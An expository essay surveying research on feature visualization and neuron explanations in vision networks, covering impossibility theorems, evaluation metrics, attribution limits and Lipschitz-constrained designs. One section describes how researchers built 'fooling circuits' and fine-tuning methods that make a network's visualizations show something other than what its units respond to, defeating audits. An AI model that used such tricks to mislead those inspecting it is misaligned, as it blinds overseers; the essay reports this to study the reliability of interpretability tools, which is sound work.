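An optimized image usually activates a unit more strongly than any image in the histogram. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel generated visualizations for 100 units in each of seven convolutional networks. They first checked that optimization could produce higher activation than any ImageNet photograph. They then weighted diversity among the images as heavily as they could while keeping each image's activation at least as high as that of the most activating photograph. Activation can therefore go higher than it does for their final images.

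Optimized images can drive units well beyond the range of activations that photographs produce, and Geirhos and colleagues relied on this gap to build a deceptive network. They added a component to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 that outputs zero until its input exceeds the highest value any photograph produced. Optimization pushes the input past that threshold, and the added component then dominates the image. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same visualization, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet didn't change.

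The gap between natural images and visualizations is smaller in a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. For some units, Geirhos and colleagues found photographs with slightly higher activations than the visualization. To make the visualizations misleading, they had to lower the threshold to the 99th percentile of natural activations, and accuracy fell from 63.92 to 63.78 per cent. Robust networks tend to have smaller Lipschitz constants, which may explain why their activations rise less during optimization.

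But in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, one of the seven networks Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested, the optimized images activated units at least as strongly as every photograph did. They ran their searches for at least 2,500 steps, while Geirhos and colleagues used 512 by default. Some of the photographs that produced higher activations than optimized images may therefore have done so because the search stopped too early.

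The gap also depends on the size of the collection. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, one photograph in 50,000 would produce an activation more than 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1.28 million, the size of the ImageNet training set, would produce one more than 4.8 above it. The gap between the same optimized image and the top photograph would therefore be smaller for the larger collection.

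The ratio of an optimized image's activity to a photograph's depends on where zero is set and which photograph is used. In the brain model that Bladon and Bent studied, the optimized image produced about four times the face-area activity of a photograph of a face. But the model's zero is an average level of brain activity, and random noise gives about $-0.02$. Measured from the response to noise, the ratio is 3.6. The comparison also used only one portrait, and another photograph might have produced more activity.

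In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) showed optimized images to two people in a brain scanner. In both participants, four of the five target regions responded more to their own images than to images optimized for other regions, although the difference was statistically significant for only three regions in one participant and one in the other. These results show that optimized images can drive the intended region of a real brain, but not how far the response exceeds the response to photographs, because the study compared optimized images only with each other.

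### The slope at the peak

Neuroscientists have a separate reason to study responses away from the maximum. A *tuning curve* shows how a neuron's average response changes with one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a set of stripes. If the curve is smooth and peaks inside the range of stimuli, its slope at the peak is zero, so small changes to the best stimulus hardly affect the response. Butts and Goldman discussed the consequences for sensory coding in 2006.

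Take a neuron that prefers vertical stripes, with the response

$$f(\theta) = 10\,e^{-\theta^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \sigma = 20^\circ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from vertical. Turning the stripes from 0 to 5 degrees lowers the response by 0.31. Turning them from 20 to 25 degrees lowers it by 1.49, nearly five times as much. If the response also varies randomly by the same amount at every angle, an observer who sees only the response can distinguish nearby angles best where the curve is steepest. This happens at $\theta = \pm\sigma$, where the response is 61 per cent of its maximum. If the variance of the noise equals the mean response, as in a simple model of nerve impulses, the best angles are $\pm\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the response there is only 37 per cent of the maximum.

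Which part of a neuron's tuning curve is most informative depends on the task. If the neuron responds most to vertical stripes, an observer who uses its response to distinguish stripes from a blank screen does best with vertical ones, because they produce the largest difference in response. The maximizer is therefore the easiest stimulus to detect, but small differences between stimuli are easier to distinguish on the flanks of the curve.

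A unit in a trained network has no such noise, but later layers can still use only differences in its activation. If the unit is smooth and its maximizer lies in the interior of the set of allowed images, the gradient there is zero, so the unit is least sensitive to small changes in the image the researcher displays. This doesn't apply when the maximizer lies on the boundary of the set, as it does for affine units.

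A unit can also respond by becoming less active than usual, which a picture of its maximum can't show. In Bladon and Bent's results, random noise gave the model's motion area, MT, an activity of about $-0.21$, but the image optimized for V1 lowered it to $-0.45$. The image optimized for the face area lowered activity in a place-preferring area from about 0.03 to $-0.15$. These are model predictions, not neural recordings, and the search's penalty on activity elsewhere partly caused them. But they show that an image can suppress a region well below its response to noise. MT's own optimized images, which contain streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph of something moving, give no reason to expect this.

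### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Defenders of activation maximization can reply that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on later layers. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 10 contributes a hundred times as much as one of 0.1.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this effect in ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The impact $I(x)$ on a photograph $x$ is the average of the two changes, each expressed as a fraction of the network's total and signed so that a helpful channel has a positive impact. They then ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and calculated

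$$\mathrm{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I(x)|},$$

the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$. If all photographs were equally important, $\mathrm{TI}(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages were as follows, with the last column giving the impact per photograph relative to the average photograph:

| Top photographs | Fraction of all | First layer | Last block of layers | All channels | Relative impact, all channels |
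|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

The 100 photographs that activate a channel most strongly have about eight times the average impact, and about ten times in the last block. But they are so few that they account for only 1.5 per cent of the channel's total impact, or 2 per cent in the last block. In the first layer, a photograph's rank hardly affects its impact. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect are programs that write descriptions of neurons. MILAN uses the top 15 photographs and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, so both base their descriptions on a very small part of what the neuron does.

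These percentages depend on the value that replaces the channel's activation. If a channel output 3 on every photograph, setting it to zero could have a large impact, even though a constant in the next layer could replace the channel. Replacing each activation with the channel's mean would count only departures from the average, which could change the top photographs' share. Oikarinen and Weng used the mean as their baseline when they scored explanations, but not for this measurement.

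The reply is stronger for units that are rarely active. If a sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on all but 0.1 per cent of photographs, those photographs account for its entire effect. A top-$k$ sparse autoencoder, the kind studied in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), keeps only the $k$ most active features for each image and sets the rest to zero, so the weaker activations have no effect on its output. But each feature is ranked against the other features on the same image, not against its own activations on other images. A feature can therefore be kept at a low value when enough of the others are weaker, and its lower activations may have a different theme. In the DINOv3 feature that Zhou and colleagues examined, for example, tennis courts appeared at lower activations than tennis balls.

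### What lies below the top

Oikarinen and Weng divided the range of each channel from zero to its maximum into eight equal intervals and plotted which ImageNet classes appeared in each. Neuron 140, in the last block, responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels. For neuron 136, the highest intervals contained snowmobiles, skis and sleds, while lower ones contained many dogs, which descriptions based on the top images missed. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its thousand classes, so any interval will contain some dogs by chance. Such a plot is evidence of a response to dogs only if they are more common in an interval than in the whole collection.

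To describe each neuron's whole range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng fitted a weighted sum of up to ten concepts to them. A separate image-and-text model used this description to predict the neuron's activations on 10,000 new photographs. For the last block of ResNet-50, the predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance. When the team fed the predicted activations back into the network, the new descriptions scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

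Some of the improvement may come from using ten weighted concepts, which can express more than a single label can, rather than from using the whole range. The model that made the predictions was also closely related to the one that helped write the best descriptions, although the advantage persisted when the team substituted a model from another family. Detailed descriptions can also be hard to follow. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of La Rosa and colleagues, who divided each neuron's range into five parts and explained each part separately, producing 15 concepts per neuron.

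People also find it difficult to judge a unit's responses away from the extremes of its activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated Borowski's two-photograph task, then made it harder by using less extreme photographs. With photographs from the extremes, participants who had seen natural examples were right about 80 per cent of the time. With photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles, performance dropped sharply, and participants who had seen synthetic visualizations did little better than guessing.

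### Tests that use only the top images

Many published checks of an explanation would not detect these failures. In a common method, raters look at a neuron's most activating images and judge whether the explanation describes them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only *recall*, the share of highly activating inputs that contain the concept. If a neuron responds only to pets, "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", even though the neuron does not respond to bears or flamingos.

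One study put 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron through two tests. The extra-labels test started with the inputs that fit a neuron's correct concept and added random inputs until the set was about twice as large. A good measure should give the enlarged set a lower score. Recall never gave a lower score, while correlation over all inputs did for 99.9 per cent of neurons. To save effort, researchers often calculate the correlation from a mixture of random inputs and the inputs that activate the neuron most. With 25 of each, the score dropped for only 60.3 per cent of neurons.

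If a concept applies to one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs it covers adds mistakes on about one more input in 1,000. A sample of 25 random inputs then has only a 2.5 per cent chance of including one of these mistakes.

In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the concept's inputs. Recall does well here, with a lower score for 98.7 per cent of neurons, but a random half includes many of the top inputs. An explanation that leaves out everything below the top is harder to catch. For the invented unit and its 100,000 photographs, the explanations "dog faces" and "car fronts" score as follows:

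| Measure | Dog faces | Car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the top 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, counting the top 0.1% as active | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, counting the top 4.1% as active | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Correlation over all photographs | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. It is one of the five measures that passed both tests, along with correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score and AUPRC, but changing the activation threshold can reverse its result. Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and note that no single threshold works well for all neurons. Correlation needs no threshold, and it also did best at matching neurons to their known concepts.

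Recent work on sparse autoencoders for vision still relies heavily on each feature's highest activations. *Beyond the Hard Budget* measures interpretability mainly by how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another, and *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examines the top images for shared concepts. A feature like the invented unit would do very well on either measure, since its top 100 images are all dog faces. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that coherent top images may not show that a feature affects what the model does, and recommends controlled interventions as well.

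*LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to describe neurons, intervenes by editing photographs to remove only the object named in the description. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding ResNet-50 neuron to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the object caused the high activation in those photographs. But removing the dog from a photograph would also reduce the invented unit's activation to nearly zero, without revealing anything about its response to cars.

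### Top examples from different datasets

The highest activations in one collection may be only moderate compared with those in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on four collections of sentences and looked at the ten sentences from each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels described people pulling out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

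To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-example sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. In most comparisons between two collections, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations did not overlap, so the top examples from one collection would not have made the top ten in the other.

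The annotators also looked at sets of top examples for random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. They found patterns in 82 per cent of those sets, about as often as for single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has learned to detect that theme. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

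## Whether worst-case theorems apply to trained networks

Bolukbasi and colleagues found their misleading neurons in a real language model, but the impossibility theorems don't involve a trained network. The theorems rest on the fact that a function's maximum doesn't determine its other values. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this insight "might seem trivial", and they write on their conference poster that one can predict "not much" about a complex function from its maximizer. The theorems cover arbitrary functions, whereas practitioners use feature visualization on units that training has shaped on a million or more photographs. Such training may never produce the pairs of functions in the proofs. If so, the theorems are correct but have little practical importance.

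### Simple counterexamples

Geirhos and colleagues reply that two ReLU neurons are enough for $f_1$ or $f_2$, so critics can't dismiss these functions as too convoluted for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to learn. They also argue that the counterexamples extend to large families of functions. For example, a unit can stay at 0 until any point between 0.2 and 0.8, then climb to 1 at 0.8, without changing its extremes.

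This shows that SGD could learn such functions, but not that it often does. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of the counterexamples may depend on the training data. Estimating it would require knowing which networks SGD tends to produce from realistic data, and they expect that this would also resolve some very large problems in learning theory. They leave the problem open.

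They also point out that an observer currently can't know in advance whether a way of reading visualizations will work for the unit they are looking at. This is true, but users rarely need certainty. If it works for 99 units in 100, not knowing which unit is the exception is an ordinary risk of error. The theorems don't establish whether it works for 99 units in 100 or for 50.

### A definition of training that excludes nothing

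Theorem 1 also covers networks trained by empirical risk minimization, but this may not answer the objection. The class includes any network that has the smallest possible expected loss for *some* distribution of inputs and labels.

Every network function with values between 0 and 1 meets this condition, because the random labelling that makes $f_1$ and $f_2$ optimal works for any other such function. The theorem for trained networks is therefore the same as the theorem for all networks. The definition also leaves out gradient descent, the starting weights and the limited number of training examples, and it treats the unit as an output fitted to labels, although a hidden unit has no labels of its own.

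A more realistic class would require the inputs to be photographs, but this helps less than the objection suggests. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for photographs, so two networks that agree on all photographs have the same loss even if they differ on other inputs. An optimized image usually lies outside the set of photographs, so its appearance depends on how the network extrapolates. The loss alone doesn't determine this extrapolation. The architecture, the starting weights and the course of gradient descent also affect it.

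### The odds between two units

The two sides can agree on the theorems and still disagree about which functions a unit is likely to compute. A user's *prior* is the probability they give, before seeing a unit's visualization, to each function the unit might compute. The theorems don't assume a prior, and the objection is in effect that the right prior for trained networks gives very little weight to the troublesome functions.

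Suppose that a unit is one of the two from earlier that share their extremes. On the photograph of the van, the unit that responds only to dogs has an activation of 0 and the other has 6. Let $p$ be the probability that the unit responds only to dogs. If the user predicts a value $g$ between 0 and 6 for the van, the expected error is

$$p\,g + (1-p)(6-g).$$

| Probability of dogs only | Error if user predicts 0 | Error if user predicts 3 | Error if user predicts 6 |
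|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 3 | 5.94 |

The best prediction is 0 if $p$ is above one half and 6 if it is below, with an expected error of $6\min(p, 1-p)$. This error is largest at even odds, where it equals 3, half the difference between the two units. Lemma 3's bound for the van is also 3, so the worst-case bound equals the error a well-informed user would expect under the least favourable odds. At odds of 99 to 1, the expected error is fifty times smaller.

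The visualization can't change the odds between these two units, because both would produce it, but it can exclude other units. Suppose that 40 per cent of the units in a layer respond only to dogs, 10 per cent to dogs and more weakly to cars, and 50 per cent only to cars. Before seeing a picture, the user should guess that a unit responds to the van, and would be right 60 per cent of the time. A picture of snouts excludes the units that respond only to cars. Four fifths of the remaining units respond only to dogs, so the user should now guess that the unit doesn't respond to the van, and would be right 80 per cent of the time. With this prior the picture is informative, even though the two remaining kinds of unit have identical extremes.

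A user could estimate such odds by testing units. If 100 randomly chosen units with dog-like visualizations all fail to respond to cars, the user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such units in that network respond to cars. The estimate might not hold for another network, or for units whose visualizations show something else.

### Whether success on one unit costs anything on another

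The "no free lunch" that Geirhos and colleagues describe depends on the odds too. An observer who is right 80 per cent of the time about one function is right only 20 per cent of the time about its reflection in the midpoint, but pays this price only if the reflected function actually turns up. If the original function has probability $q$ and the reflected one has probability $1-q$, the observer's average accuracy is

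$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

This is 50 per cent at even odds but 77 per cent at $q = 0.95$. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems for machine learning, proved in the 1990s, likewise depend on giving every possible function equal weight.

It is implausible that a dog detector and its reflection are equally likely. The reflected unit would be active on nearly every photograph without a dog and inactive on nearly every photograph of one, yet it would reach its maximum on a particular image of a dog. There is no obvious reason why training would produce such units as often as dog detectors.

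The unit that responds to dogs and cars is a much more plausible alternative, and misreading it causes fewer errors on average. Suppose again that 1 per cent of photographs show dogs and 4 per cent show car fronts. A user who takes the unit for a dog detector puts 96 per cent of photographs on the correct side of the midpoint, so this user does well on both units. But someone who always answered "closer to the minimum" would be right for 95 per cent of photographs, so most of that accuracy doesn't come from the picture. All the errors fall on cars, so a user who only wants to know about cars would be wrong every time.

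### Simplicity bias

Research suggests that networks are often much more likely to learn some functions than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2019), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a small network with seven binary inputs. Assigning a binary output to each of the 128 input combinations gives $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. When they chose the weights at random, some simple functions came up repeatedly. Rahaman and colleagues reported in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019) that networks trained by gradient descent learn the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts.

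A preference for slow variation counts against some of the counterexamples. The function $P$, which is 0 except for a narrow peak, and $Q$, which is 1 except for a narrow dip, both need very steep slopes. It doesn't help with $f_1$ and $f_2$, because rotating the graph of one by half a turn gives the graph of the other. Any measure of simplicity that ignores such a rotation must rate them equally. But it may favour their average,

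$$h(x) = \tfrac{5}{3}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8)\right],$$

which climbs in a straight line from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at 0.8. It has the same extremes, also needs only two ReLU neurons, and is half as steep. A user who believes that training strongly favours gentle slopes can reasonably predict $h$ and expect a small error, although the worst-case error is still 0.5.

This reasoning is harder to apply to images. A network may need fewer units overall if rare causes share one, even though a unit that responds only to dogs may seem simpler to a person than one that also responds to cars. Ordinary training produced GoogLeNet's unit for cats, foxes and cars, so any bias in training doesn't rule out mixed units. The research on simplicity also mainly concerns the output of a whole network, and it may not apply to how a hidden unit responds to an image far from every photograph.

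### Networks that someone has altered

The habits of ordinary training are a poor guide if whoever supplies the network wants to mislead the user. Geirhos and colleagues show how easily someone could do this with what they call a *fooling circuit*. They start with two existing units in a network, one with an activation $D$ that responds to donuts and one with an activation $F$ that responds to feathers. They then train a small classifier to recognize whether the input is a photograph ($z = 1$) or an image from some stage of activation maximization ($z = 0$). The new unit computes

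$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kz) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kz - k),$$

where $k$ is at least as large as either activation ever gets. For a photograph, the first term is 0 and the second is $F$. For an optimized image, the first term is $D$ and the second is 0. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

With one such circuit for each unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, they could rearrange the layer's visualizations as they liked. The classifier labelled 99.49 per cent of held-out images correctly, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.15 to 68.74 per cent. The altered network gave the same answer as the original on 99.52 per cent of ImageNet-V2 images.

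Ordinary training is unlikely to build this circuit, but gradient descent can produce misleading visualizations if the training objective rewards them. Geirhos and colleagues report that Bareeva and colleagues showed in 2024 how to manipulate visualizations by fine-tuning (training an existing network further). A regulator who audits a company's network therefore can't assume that its units are typical of ordinary training. The worst case is the right standard for such audits, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization isn't reliable for them. They concede that a user who knows about a particular trick can easily detect it, but they expect new tricks to follow.

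### How well people predict trained units

Experiments with people give some idea of how likely the worst case is in unaltered networks. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a different part of each copy with a 90 × 90 pixel square. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time.

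Most participants first saw nine reference images for the unit. These were either synthetic visualizations, strongly activating photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images. There were 50 crowdworkers in each condition, and two of the researchers also completed the task:

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Researchers correct |
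|---|---|---|
| Synthetic visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for crowdworkers with synthetic visualizations, while its results section gives 67. By either figure, crowdworkers without any reference images achieved more than half of this advantage over guessing. People evidently have useful expectations about which parts of a photograph matter to a network. Two simple rules also did well, each choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time. One chose the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast, and the other chose the copy that left the main object more visible.

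Visualizations added seven or eight percentage points to this. The difference is statistically significant, and the experimenters sampled the units at random from different layers, so it is evidence that people's usual way of reading visualizations works better than chance on this network's units. This result is consistent with the worst-case theorems but doesn't follow from them. The gain is small, though, and photographs produced the same gain. Results for most units were close to chance or just above it, and results for one were clearly below.

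These odds apply only to a narrow range of inputs. Every test image was a partly covered version of a photograph near the top of the unit's activation range, so the experiment didn't measure how well people predict responses to ordinary photographs. The poor results in Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's harder two-photograph task suggest that visualizations help less with those.

Bladon and Bent obtained face-like images for the face area, a more favourable example because the images agree with what neuroscientists already knew about that area. But Bladon and Bent chose regions with known preferences, so their success is weaker evidence about regions whose preferences are unknown. They also warn that optimized images go beyond the natural distribution, so using them to infer what a region "really encodes" risks relying on quirks of the model.

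### Straighter paths and easier units

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a property that might distinguish readable units from misleading ones. They reasoned from their theory that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and measured simplicity by how straight the optimization path was. If a unit is affine, its gradient is the same everywhere, so plain gradient ascent follows a straight line.

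They studied 84 Inception-V1 units for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured how well people, aided by visualizations, could tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs that activated it most, optimized each for 512 steps, and recorded the angle between successive gradients. Smaller angles at the beginning of the path went with higher human scores (Spearman rank correlation $-0.36$, $p = 0.001$), but the correlation weakened when they included later steps. They also measured how far each path strayed from the straight line between its first and last images and found no relation to the human scores (correlation 0.02, $p = 0.86$).

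A correlation of $-0.36$ accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variance in the rankings. Geirhos and colleagues examined many path lengths and highlighted the early steps, where the relation was strongest, so the $p$-value probably overstates the evidence. They call the result very preliminary. The relation may be stronger at early steps because the paths began at photographs and the human test also used photographs, so a unit's behaviour near photographs may matter more than its behaviour near the final image.

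The link to the theorems is also weaker than it seems, because even a linear unit can have an uninformative maximizer on the box of valid images.

### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

A similar dispute concerns *feature attribution*, methods that score how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that many of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model.

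An example with one feature shows how completeness can hide a model's behaviour. Let the baseline be all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and let the input be 0.8. The model $u(x) = x$ has an output of 0.8 and an average of 0.5, so the feature's score must be 0.3. A second model, $v$, joins the following points with straight lines:

| $x$ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
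| $v(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The output of $v$ at 0.8 and its average are the same as those of $u$, so its score is also 0.3. But increasing the feature slightly from 0.8 raises the output of $u$ and lowers that of $v$. Suppose a user who sees a score of 0.3 answers "raises" with probability $a$. The user is right with probability $a$ for $u$ and $1-a$ for $v$, so they can't be right more than half the time for both. Linearity extends the example to models that add up the effects of several features, because each feature can then be treated separately.

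The argument about attributions, like the one about feature visualization, relies on two functions that the user can't tell apart. A feature visualization shows the extremes of a unit over all inputs, whereas an attribution describes one input and compares it with an average. An attribution can therefore reflect the model's outputs on ordinary inputs, but the user still can't distinguish the two functions. The main theorem for visualizations bounds the error of a predicted activation, while the result for attributions concerns a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether it relies on a misleading feature.

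The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It is therefore open to the same objection, that training might rarely produce a model like $v$. They address this objection more directly than the theory of feature visualization does, with an average-case result and tests on networks trained by SGD. They also find that, once the user has a definite question, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many attribution methods.

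Users can sometimes check whether an impossibility theorem's conditions hold. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method can produce a faithful, stable and complete ranking of features when the features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of others. The order of a collinear pair is effectively random. Users can measure collinearity in the data before training a model, but nobody has a comparable test to predict from a unit's training data whether its visualization will mislead.

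### Explanations that narrow the set of functions

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, take a more general approach. They ask how much an explanation reduces the complexity of the class of functions that a model might belong to. They use *Rademacher complexity*, which describes how well functions in a class can fit random noise. To measure it, one assigns random signs to a sample of inputs and finds the function in the class whose values best match the signs. An explanation is informative if the functions consistent with it are less able to fit random signs than those consistent with the model's prediction alone.

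They study explanations of single predictions on tabular data, but the same calculation works for a visualization. If all functions with values between 0 and 1 are possible, the best match is 1 on inputs with a plus sign and 0 on the rest, for an average score of 0.5. If the user then learns that the unit's activation runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the best match becomes 0.7 on the pluses and 0.2 on the minuses, and the average score drops to $(0.7 - 0.2)/2 = 0.25$. Learning which two images produce those values doesn't lower the score further unless the sample includes one of them. By this criterion, only the two values, not the images, are informative about a black-box unit, which agrees with Proposition 1 and Theorem 1.

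The result changes if the starting class of functions is smaller. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients aren't informative for all differentiable functions, but are for those with small gradients and low curvature. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, become informative for Lipschitz functions. SHAP explanations aren't informative for decision trees in general but are for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues conjecture that if useful explanations of this kind exist for every input, the model must already be simple.

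This approach allows the starting class to depend on the training algorithm, so the class could in principle reflect any bias SGD has towards simple functions. But Günther and colleagues don't analyse how training produced the function. They also treat each function as either possible or impossible, without assigning probabilities. If training made units that respond to both dogs and cars rare but not impossible, those units would stay in the class alongside units that respond only to dogs, and a picture of snouts would still be consistent with either kind.

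## Constrained networks and added measurements

Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces units with misleading maximizers, but a developer can avoid the question by building a network whose units belong to a suitable class. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers must either move away from activation maximization or make much stronger assumptions about the network, which its architecture could enforce. Someone who cannot change the network can instead measure the unit's response to more images.

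Four existing designs constrain a network's units in different ways:

| Design | What is guaranteed | Where it holds | Does it reach the pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-constrained | Activations change no faster than a known rate | Every layer | Yes, for all images |
| Adversarially trained | Nothing, though outputs tend to change little near training images | The network's output | Only as far as tests show |
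| B-cos | A unit responds fully only to inputs aligned with its weights | Every unit, relative to its own input | Directly in the first layer, and one image at a time after that |
| Prototype | The response depends only on the distance to a known prototype | The prototype layer | No |

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network can't stretch distances if none of its layers does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers use this fact. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU doesn't stretch them at all. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants limits how much the whole network can stretch distances. For an ordinary network this limit is too large to be useful, but a developer who keeps each layer's constant at 1 or below also keeps the product at 1 or below.

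*LipNeXt* uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve every distance. It avoids attention, whose slope is hard to control, and ordinary convolutions. A convolution of one channel that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the channel and may flip its sign, so the network combines neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels.

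The guarantee runs from the pixels to every layer, because the first few layers of such a network are themselves a network with a constant of at most 1. It also covers every image, including static and optimized images. But a small constant $L$ only helps if the unit's range is large, since the radius within which the user can be sure of a high activation depends on the ratio of the two. Halving all of a network's outputs halves both and changes nothing. Developers therefore also train for a wide margin between the highest class score and the next. With Euclidean distances, the predicted class can't change within a radius of

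$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

so a margin of 0.2 with $L = 1$ certifies a radius of 0.14. As Brau and colleagues point out, this proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

The cost in accuracy is still high on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* compares its largest networks, which have two billion weights, with BRONet, a 2025 design with 86 million:

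| Network | Target radius | Accuracy | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Inception-V1, a much older and smaller network without this constraint, gets 69.15 per cent. A LipNeXt network trained with extra generated images classifies 92.7 per cent of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, and 81.7 per cent are both correct and certified at a radius of 0.14. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) controls this by adjusting a temperature in the training loss.

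Even the larger radius is too small to help someone interpret a visualization, because it covers only near-copies of an image and doesn't extend from an optimized image to a photograph.

Some designs require the score's gradient to have a length of exactly 1, instead of at most 1. Near the boundary between two classes, a smooth score of this kind equals the distance to the boundary in pixel space, so a score of 0.5 means that the nearest image on the boundary is 0.5 away. The user still can't tell from the score what the images on either side look like.

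### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to make a network stable near its training images. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the worst loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization in adversarial training has the same problem as activation maximization: a gradient search may find a harmful change $\delta$ but miss a worse one. Training thus minimizes only a lower bound on the worst loss. Brau and colleagues therefore class adversarial training as a method that increases robustness without guaranteeing it. Even a perfect inner search would constrain the network only near its training images, and an image produced by activation maximization usually lies far from all of them.

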